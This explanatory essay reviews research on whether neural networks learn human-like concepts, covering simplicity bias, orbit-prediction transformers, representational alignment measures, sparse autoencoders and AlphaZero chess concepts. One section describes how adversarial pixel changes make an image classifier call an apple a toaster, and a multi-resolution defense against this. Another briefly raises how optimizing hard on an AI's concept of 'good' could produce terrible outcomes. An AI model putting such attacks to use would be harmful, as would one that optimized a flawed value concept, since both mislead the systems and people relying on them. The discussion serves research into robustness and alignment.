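### Two flower beds

Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, gave people and networks the same choice between a simpler and a more flexible explanation. On each trial, participants saw ten dots and two shapes. They were asked to imagine the shapes as flower beds and the dots as seeds from one flower growing somewhere in one of them, and to decide which bed was more likely to contain the flower.

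Suppose one bed is a single point and the other is a line one meter long, with its midpoint one meter from the point. The seeds scatter around the flower with a standard deviation of one meter, and their average position is halfway between the beds. The best spot on the line explains the seeds as well as the point does, but the other spots explain them less well. If we average over all the places the flower could be, the odds favor the point by about 1.4 to 1. This averaging penalizes the line for its flexibility, even if we considered both beds equally likely at the start.

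The 202 participants were in four groups, and each group saw beds that differed mainly in one kind of flexibility. Piasini and colleagues measured how strongly each kind influenced people's choices, on a scale where 0 is no influence and 1 is the best amount. They then repeated the experiment with new participants, who only had to say which bed was nearer to the center of the dots. Flexibility is irrelevant to that question, so the best amount of influence in this task is 0.

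| How the beds differed | People asked which bed held the flower | People asked which bed was nearer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Edges | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Size | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Shape | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People preferred the simpler bed in both experiments, often more strongly than they should according to the theory. They probably didn't learn this preference during the task. In the first experiment, an ideal player who ignored flexibility would have given only about five fewer correct answers in the whole session, and people received feedback only after every 100 trials.

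The researchers also trained 50 copies of a neural network on each version of the task. The networks that learned to find the flower's bed came closer to the ideal preferences than people did and varied less, but those that learned to find the nearer bed showed almost no preference for simplicity.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the networks trained on correct answers until they performed well, while people had brief instructions and a lifetime of habits. But it does separate a bias toward computing simple functions, which Mingard and colleagues measured, from a preference for simple explanations. "Choose the nearer bed" is a simple function, but a network that computes it gives no advantage to simple explanations. A network's built-in bias therefore doesn't determine how it will weigh one explanation of the world against another. Training can make its preference for simple explanations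 strong, weak or absent.

### The odd quadrilateral

Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021) showed participants six four-sided shapes and had them find the one with a corner out of place. The other five were sometimes squares or rectangles and sometimes less regular shapes. According to the summary in *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision*, people found the odd shape faster and more accurately when the others were regular. This was true of adults and children, including Himba participants without Western-style schooling. Baboons did about equally well with every shape.

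A standard image-recognition network accounted for the baboons' performance but not for people's. To match people, the researchers had to add a second model that counted discrete properties such as right angles, equal sides and parallel lines.

Regular shapes also have shorter descriptions. Ignoring position and orientation, one number specifies a square, two specify a rectangle, and five specify an irregular quadrilateral. On this task, people were therefore more sensitive to description length than the network was. TCB's argument assumes the opposite, that an AI would follow description length more closely than people do.

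The effect of regularity on people's accuracy may be less gradual than it first appears. *Impact of Education and Music Training on the Development of Abstract Thinking* reports a version of the task with schoolchildren. Kindergarteners made errors on fewer than 47 percent of trials with squares and rectangles and on 64 to 75 percent with less regular shapes, compared with about 83 percent expected from guessing. Without the squares and rectangles, the children's accuracy no longer rose steadily with regularity, although adults' accuracy did in the original experiment. The children may have relied more on two familiar shapes than on a general sense of geometric simplicity.

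Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck found in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (2016) that networks trained only to recognize objects in photographs became sensitive to many of the shape features that matter in human vision. A network may thus detect that two sides are parallel without using that fact to describe the whole shape more briefly. Both results concern image-recognition networks much older than today's systems.

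### Orbits without Newton

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to falling objects and tides. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also arrives at Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its input was a list of planets' positions at regular intervals, and its task was to predict the next ones. It did this extremely well. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming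 that the planet would stay where it was.

Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a new task, predicting forces, to see how it generalized from limited data. How a learner fills in what its data leave out reveals its inductive bias. If the network already described orbits in Newton's terms, it should learn to predict forces easily. The researchers continued its training on the planets of our solar system, supplying the correct force at 1 percent of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

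In a larger test, the network trained on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems. Vafa and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for new systems. They ran the search on five samples of systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a check, they made the same predictions with a very simple method that had direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the data were sufficient for a learner that used the right variables.

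These formulas probably aren't the alien physics that TCB's worry would lead us to expect, though they look like it. Symbolic regression always returns the best formula it can find, even when no short formula fits well. The search could combine sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, so messy predictions would tend to produce strange expressions. The results are good evidence that the network's force predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network had five coherent laws of its own.

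A related experiment with the board game Othello suggests that networks instead learn the distinctions that matter for their training task and lose others. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from earlier ones, and nearly all their predictions were legal. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. People who play Othello care about the whole board because they want to win, but this network was never trained to win.

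### Was the orbit test fair?

The network may have had little need to learn about forces. According to the appendix, Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. They left out the planets' pull on one another, so the program that produced the data never had to calculate a force. The shortest program for the same data might not have to either. Newton's law is valuable because it covers many phenomena besides orbits, but the network's data covered only orbits.

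This explains why the network lacked the concept of force before the test, but not why it failed to learn it afterwards. An ideal learner given correct forces from thousands of systems would soon find such a short formula. Vafa and colleagues also supplied two correct values from each test orbit, which made it easier to work out the effect of the masses. When they tried a version with two bodies of similar mass, the search again returned a wrong formula.

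Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's internal map of space was still too rough for it to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

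The researchers trained new networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with random noise added to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Then they tested how well a simple formula could calculate various quantities from the network's internal activity, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
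|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one given only two computed something very close to Newton's force. The network with the long history also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

The same kind of network can arrive at either of two human theories, depending on how much of the past it can use. This counts against the idea that networks naturally find alien physics, but the experiment couldn't easily have detected it, because Liu and colleagues looked only for quantities that physicists already know. The planets in the experiment also all orbited the same sun, so the networks never had to learn how force depends on the sun's mass.

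Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, that the additional training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a simple formula to its internal activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full retraining on forces, the network's own predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. Every system in the retraining data had a star of the same mass, and the retrained network had partly lost its record of the planet's speed and distance.

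Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the networks that Internò and colleagues tested had learned to predict well. Readings of their internal activity correlated with the energy of the gas at about 0.2 at most, but full retraining raised the correlation to 0.71. The retraining had taught the network something new, so the higher correlation was little evidence of what the network had learned before.

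The two sides partly measure different things. Internò and colleagues show that the network contains information about force. Vafa and colleagues ask whether the network relies on such information when it learns something new, and they point out that researchers can often read several descriptions of a system from the same internal activity without knowing which one the network uses. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted is also imperfect. It includes the 1/r² term, but adds a leftover term instead of multiplying by the masses.

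In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked whether models have moved from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they can. The 2026 experiments suggest that fairly small design changes bring a network much closer to understanding.

### What language models may have copied

Unlike a network trained only on orbits, a language model could have learned what counts as simple from people's writing, because its training text is full of human explanations, classifications and jokes about overcomplicated theories.

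*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) tested language models on tasks similar to the human experiments with amoebas and "wudsy" shapes. The models had to work out a concept from labelled examples in their prompt. Their performance correlated strongly with Boolean complexity. Like people, they did better when a short logical formula defined the concept.

This similarity could come from the network's design, since Mingard and colleagues found a simplicity bias in networks that had never processed any text. But those experiments concern how parameters determine a function, whereas a language model learns from a prompt without changing its parameters. The model could instead have learned to prefer short rules from text in which people favor them. Training the same kind of network on sequences that no person wrote, and then testing it on the same concepts,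 would help distinguish these explanations.

The correlation also doesn't show that people and language models build concepts from the same primitives, because very different primitives can predict similar answers, as they did in the "wudsy" experiment. To find out, researchers would have to compare the particular mistakes that people and models make while learning, as Piantadosi and colleagues did for people.

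A language model that has read about a simple law won't necessarily try it first. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of them. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but called the forces "outcomes". All three models had surely encountered Newton's law many times in training, yet most of their predictions of the force at the other times were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced the three tested, so it is weak evidence about current models.

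Human text also reflects people's decisions about which details to leave out. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) gives the example of someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground and remembers "big scary dog near kids". The shorter version takes less memory but loses the dog's breed. The paper cautions that numerical measures of this trade-off are only a proxy for how people abstract and reason.

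Color words show the same trade-off across whole languages. A language with two color words is easy to use but tells the listener little, while one with hundreds would be precise but burdensome. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, treat a vocabulary as a compression scheme that minimizes

complexity − β × accuracy

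Complexity is how much information about the speaker's meaning goes into choosing a word, and accuracy is how much the listener can learn about the color from the word. The number β sets the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the color vocabularies of human languages are close to the best possible tradeoff between complexity and accuracy. The ideal vocabularies they calculated for different values of β also resembled real ones.

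An ideal compressor can therefore arrive at something like human color categories without copying them, if it starts from colors as people perceive them. Even with the same data, two ideal compressors could divide the colors differently if they weighted accuracy differently, and languages vary in this way too. A language model can instead learn the categories from text. To predict English well, it has to learn roughly where English speakers put the boundary between blue and green, even if its own design might have favored a different one.

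## Do the concepts inside trained models resemble human concepts?

A trained network turns each input into rows of numbers, one for each layer. Two networks' rows may differ in length, and the individual numbers may not correspond. Researchers therefore compare networks by checking whether both place the same items near each other. They have done this only with real trained networks, not with an ideal learner.

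### Comparing neighbors

Suppose one network processes photographs of five things and another processes their captions. The table uses invented data to show each item's nearest neighbor in each network, meaning the item with the most similar row of numbers.

| Item | Nearest in the image network | Nearest in the language network | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Cherry | Cherry | Yes |
| Cherry | Apple | Apple | Yes |
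| Banana | Taxi | Apple | No |
| Taxi | Fire engine | Fire engine | Yes |
| Fire engine | Taxi | Taxi | Yes |

Four of the five neighbors match, so the score is 0.8. Two unrelated networks would score 0.25 on average, because each item has four possible neighbors. With larger collections, researchers usually compare the k nearest neighbors of each item:

score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbors / k)

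For n items, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1).

This score ignores distance. Both networks pair the apple with the cherry, but one might place them much closer together than the other does. Other measures compare whole layouts. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items and equals 1 only if the two layouts are the same apart from their overall size.

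### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind the shadows we perceive. The researchers compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on many tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more. They also compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures the image networks represented as similar.

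They suggest that AI systems come to resemble each other because few internal arrangements work for many tasks at once, and larger networks are more likely to find the best one. Networks' bias toward simple functions should narrow the choice further. TCB feared that a preference for simplicity would make an AI's models alien, but on this account it makes AI systems more alike. Their concepts would also resemble ours only if ours arose under similar pressures.

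Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof about an idealized world. In it, a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together or at unrelated times. The best such network makes the similarity of a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If thunder and lightning occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is 3, the base-2 logarithm of 8. If every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share either, then images occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do. A network trained on the images therefore learns the same similarities as one trained on the sentences.

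Real images and sentences match less closely. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their highest alignment score between language and vision was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

### How much agreement is real?

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. The first is width, the number of values in each row. With a fixed number of items, the CKA score of two unrelated networks rises as their rows get longer. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Two networks of 12 layers have 144 pairs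 of layers to compare, and two of 48 layers have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures. They then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, to find out what scores arise by chance. If s is the real score and τ is a threshold that shuffled data exceed only about 5 percent of the time, the corrected score is

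(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large pair scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35. The large pair looks more alike at first, but the corrected scores are 0.125 for the small pair and 0.077 for the large one.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. After the correction, CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the image networks more closely in which items were neighbors, but not in how far apart the neighbors were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods.

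*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the loss of the wider agreement. It argues that the two measures compared, neighbor overlap and CKA, differ in two ways at once, since neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. This measure joins each network's items into a single tree, using the shortest links that will connect them all, and counts the links that two networks share. This overlap also rose with capability after the correction.

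Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that any such tree must include the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. These made up about 88 percent of the links the networks shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbor test. But they also found a fault in the EPFL correction, whose threshold can depend on the layers with the highest chance score even when the best real match is in other layers. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend in CKA into a falling one. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after correction. It therefore remains unclear whether the overall layouts converge.

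Even the agreement about neighbors is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbors may be near only because nothing is closer. In a collection of millions, the image network may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same model of car. The overlap between the image network's ten nearest neighbors and the language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the test itself doesn't force scores down to nearly zero.

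When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 percent of each collection, the overlap between images and text stayed stable. Longer captions improved the match, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. The match also leveled off among recent language models as their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rose. Image networks and language models thus match fairly well in what they represent as a car, but much less in which cars they represent as most alike. The broad match may be enough for two parties to refer to the same object, but an explanation may depend on the finer distinctions.

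A perfect similarity score also wouldn't show what the shared patterns represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activity occurs for apples and also for wax apples in poor light, it could represent apples or anything that looks like an apple. Similarity scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because two networks could share the pattern in either case.

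### Which is the odd one out?

Machines that agree with each other may still disagree with people. To compare machines with people, psychologists use a task described in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019). People see photographs of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and pick the one least like the other two. The third object affects how people compare the other two. Tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, but people may pair milk with wine if the third object is wine.

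A computer can work backward from these choices to the features behind them. It gives each object a score of zero or more on a number of dimensions, and adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible. To find how similar two objects are, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds the results. Here is an invented example with two dimensions:

| Object | Food | Drink |
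|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 |
| Milk | 2 | 2 |
| Wine | 2 | 2 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

Tomato and milk have a similarity of 4, and table has a similarity of 0 with each, so table is the odd one out. If wine replaces table, tomato becomes the odd one out, because milk and wine have a similarity of 8 and tomato has a similarity of only 4 with each.

Du and colleagues compared people with two AI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, in this way. According to the summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they analyzed 4.7 million judgments and recovered 66 dimensions for people and for each model. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret. Some were categories, such as "animal-related", and others were visual features, such as "fine-grained pattern". These dimensions closely matched the human ones and also matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces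 and places.

People often disagree on this task. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses how often people agree to estimate that no model could predict more than about 68 percent of their choices. Guessing would predict a third. Concepts extracted from language models predicted fewer choices than the estimated maximum.

A model can also match people on one task without having a stable set of concepts. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, a 2023 paper, tested GPT-3, an early language model. Dimensions recovered from its odd-one-out choices predicted its other choices on the same task with 78 percent accuracy, about the same as for people. But when the researchers also asked it to list objects' features and rate how similar pairs of objects were, the three tasks implied different structures,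 whereas people's answers were consistent across tasks. Newer models may be more consistent.

These experiments can't detect every kind of alien concept. The 1,854 objects are things people have already named, so a model might sort them as we do and still have other concepts that cut across our categories.

### Apples that become toasters

Networks and people can agree on ordinary pictures and still differ greatly. An attacker can take a photograph of an apple and calculate which tiny change to each pixel would most increase a network's score for "toaster". After enough of these changes, the network confidently classifies the picture as a toaster, although people still see an apple with some faint noise. Researchers call such pictures adversarial images.

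In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to prevent this by having a network process each picture at several resolutions. The method shrinks copies of the picture to different sizes, adds random noise, enlarges the copies and adds more noise, as *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains. The network receives all the copies together, and the method combines classifications from several of the network's layers. Shrinking a picture averages neighboring pixels, which tends to remove faint patterns, so a change that works at every resolution usually has to be larger and more visible.

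The remaining attacks produced changes that people could understand. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it colored the elephant green and added spikes. These are selected examples, and an attack designed specifically for this method might find changes that make no sense to people. Still, the examples suggest that a fairly simple change in how a network processes pictures can bring its concepts closer to ours.

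### Are shared concepts natural or only convergent?

The 2026 essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses these pictures to argue for a weaker claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis. It compares shared concepts to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes because they all needed to swim fast. But they also all have a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses have no backbone and look very different. The essay argues that learners likewise form similar concepts when they have similar data and face similar pressures, and that some of these concepts also depend on how the learner is built.

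On this view, the more another mind's situation resembles ours, the more concepts we share with it. According to the essay, as in Minsky's work, every mind is likely to economize on computation, so aliens should have arithmetic and geometry and think in terms of objects. If they were about our size and lived in similar surroundings, they would probably also have concepts like "container" and "tool". They would probably share "chair", "money" and "promise" only if they studied us or learned from our data.

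The essay also warns that this agreement may fail under strong optimization. Suppose a network's score for "apple" adds points for a round shape, a red or green color, and a texture too faint for people to notice. In ordinary photographs the three occur together, so the score identifies apples reliably. But a search for the picture with the highest possible score can fill the image with the texture and drop the shape and color. Similarly, the essay argues, an AI's concept of good might agree with ours in nearly every ordinary case, yet lead to terrible results if a powerful system searched for whatever scored highest on it. The essay leaves open whether AI systems' concept of good is this fragile.

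In the comments, one defender of natural abstractions replies that the pressures that matter are nearly universal, because every learner has to predict well and use little time and memory. The defender also expects agents with different senses to share many concepts, but guesses that "good" is not a natural abstraction. The two sides may therefore not disagree much about the example with the highest stakes.

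Another exchange is about what makes things similar. Colors that are close together when described by red, green and blue may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. One commenter concludes that no grouping is natural unless one way of describing things is privileged. A defender answers that the theory relies on information, which doesn't depend on the choice of description. In the defender's example, dots are drawn at random from two sources and then warped until no clusters are visible. The shortest description of the dots still includes the two sources, so a learner could rediscover them.

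This reply also means that a low similarity score doesn't refute the theorems about natural latents, which guarantee only that one mind's concept can be calculated from another's. Neighbor overlap and CKA measure layout, and warping a layout can change every neighbor without destroying any information. But the probabilistic version of the theorem limits only the average error over likely observations, whereas an adversarial search looks for unlikely ones. Two concepts could meet the theorem's conditions and still differ in the cases a strong optimizer would find.

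### What would a machine learn without us?

Nearly all the networks in these comparisons learned from text that people wrote or photographs that people took. Photographers choose subjects that interest them and usually keep the whole object in the frame, so a network can pick up human categories without labels. Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement between images and text unsurprising because both come from overlapping parts of the internet. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning and performance, which could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

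Huh and colleagues calculated the similarity of each pair of colors from how often the two occur together in small photographs, without using captions. The resulting arrangement of colors roughly matched the one people perceive, and language models trained on text gave a similar arrangement. This is evidence that regularities in the world contribute to the agreement. The test is only partial, however, because people chose what to photograph and camera makers design color sensors to suit human eyes.

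A machine that learned only from physical measurements would avoid much of this influence, and it might describe the world in unfamiliar variables. For example, a double pendulum is a rod that swings from a fixed point, with a second rod swinging from its end. Four numbers determine how it will move, and physicists normally use the angle and the speed of rotation of each rod. A network trained to predict its motion could instead keep track of the sum and the difference of the two angles. If the angles are 30 and 50 degrees, the network would store 80 and 20, which contain the same information. People could easily convert these back into the angles, but a network could also mix all four numbers in far more complicated ways.

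Shi and colleagues prove that more data can't always settle such a choice. They studied a linear autoencoder, a very simple network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. Many different internal descriptions give equally good reconstructions. Under an idealized form of training, the random starting parameters determine which description the network ends up with, and no amount of data makes two networks' descriptions match exactly. If training also penalizes large parameters, the descriptions of two networks trained on the same data do match. This shared pressure produces agreement that shared data alone can't, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis would lead us to expect. The proof covers only this simple network, and tests on more realistic networks contradicted several of the paper's predictions.

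An unfamiliar method can also be perfectly intelligible once someone has worked it out. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. People count forward or subtract 12 from 14, but a network can do the sum with trigonometry. It represents each hour as an angle, at 30 degrees per hour, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. To add angles A and B, it calculates

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

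sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For 9 and 5 o'clock, the angles are 270 and 150 degrees. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87, so the resulting angle is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Few people would work out the time this way, but anyone who knows trigonometry can check every step. It would be hard to recognize the sines and cosines in a network that stores them as unlabeled numbers, mixed together across many parameters.

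## Can interpretability explain a concept that people have no word for?

Researchers could decode the network's clock arithmetic because they already knew trigonometry. A concept that nobody has used is harder to explain, because a researcher who found it wouldn't recognize it. Interpretability therefore needs a test of success that doesn't depend on recognition, and a practical one is whether an explanation lets a person predict or do something they couldn't before. For instance, someone who understands the clock network should be able to predict that adding 30 degrees to a stored angle moves the answer forward by one hour.

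### Sparse autoencoders

A layer of a language model holds thousands of numbers, and each number typically responds to many unrelated things. One explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept its own combination of them, called a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate these directions again:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the layer's activity x at each word.
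2. An encoder turns x into a list of feature strengths. The list is usually much longer than x, and no strength is below zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds x by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimize

   (squared difference between x and the rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The number λ sets the penalty for using features, so only a few are active at a time. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate each feature most and writes a label for it.

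Suppose a layer has only three numbers, the feature "fruit" has the direction (1, 1, 0), and "red" has the direction (0, 1, 1). If the word "apple" produces the activity (2, 3, 1), the autoencoder can rebuild it exactly as twice "fruit" plus once "red", which gives a reader two labels in place of three meaningless numbers.

The rebuilt activity usually doesn't match the original exactly. If "apple" produced (2, 3, 1.5) instead, the same two features would leave 0.5 unexplained in the third number. That is less than 2 percent of the total by the squared measure, but the model might use this remainder to tell fresh apples from rotten ones. When researchers put the rebuilt activity back into a model, its predictions generally get worse, so the remainder contains something the model uses. A concept that is rare, or that the model doesn't store as a single direction, is especially likely to be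 part of the remainder.

The features also depend on how many the researchers allow. A small dictionary might have one feature for birds, while a larger one has separate features for robins, ducks and owls, and neither is the model's own list of concepts. The larger dictionary may also lose the general bird feature, because training penalizes the total strength of active features, by λ per unit. Suppose the activity for "robin" is the sum of two perpendicular parts of length 1, one shared by all birds and one specific to robins. Two separate features, each with a strength of 1, incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "robin" feature that includes both parts incurs only about 1.41λ, so training favors it.

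The labels make the features look closer to human concepts than they are. If the passages that activate a feature most are all about robins, the person labeling it will write "robins", even if the feature also responds weakly to kites and church steeples. If no familiar word fits, that person has to choose the nearest one or set the feature aside. A better check is to give the label to someone else and ask them to predict how strongly new passages will activate the feature, including ones that activate it only weakly.

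### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so it couldn't have copied its concepts from people. Even so, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from its internal activity (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

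AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. In each position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They then looked for a set of weights v, with as little total weight as possible, that satisfied

v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t) at every move t

Here z is a layer's activity, and v · z multiplies each number in z by its weight in v and adds the results. If the activity is (2, 5, 1) on the preferred continuation and (2, 3, 4) on the rejected one, putting all the weight on the second number gives 5 for the preferred continuation and 3 for the rejected one. The weights then represent something the preferred plan has more of. The researchers reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.

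Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to only one position. They filtered the candidates in two ways.

To test whether a concept was teachable, they collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a useful concept's positions should help the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

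To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns of activity that occur in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns that occur in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1 percent, which leaves about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. However, the test depends on how AlphaZero's network encodes human games. It can show that a pattern is rare in human play, but not that the idea is unknown to people, because a grandmaster might know an idea and seldom use it.

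The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
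|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn and exposing the king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. White could then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. White would be lost in the same position if the pawn had not advanced. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

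The scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls, adding up to 11 puzzles, would have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, so chance is a more plausible explanation than the published figure suggests.

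The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions. The weaker version of AlphaZero learned less from random positions than from examples of a concept, but the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but point out that players at this level look for unusual moves anyway.

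If the gain is real, the grandmasters learned to do something they couldn't do before, so the teaching passes the test for a successful explanation. But nobody can yet state what they learned. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear what the puzzles for the bishop concept have in common, and they describe the concept only roughly, as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces. The grandmasters also already knew the rules and tactics behind every move in AlphaZero's plans, so a beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same examples.

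### New words for machine concepts

Chess players use the words "fork" and "pin" so they don't have to describe these patterns every time. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for machine concepts in the same way. One candidate is whatever general pattern led AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to its surprising 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol.

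Hewitt and colleagues also want new words for concepts that look familiar. In 2017 OpenAI reported that a single number inside a network tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment_M" instead, with M for machine, to remind readers that the network's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out. This would help with the bias in labels for sparse autoencoders, but it wouldn't reveal the differences.

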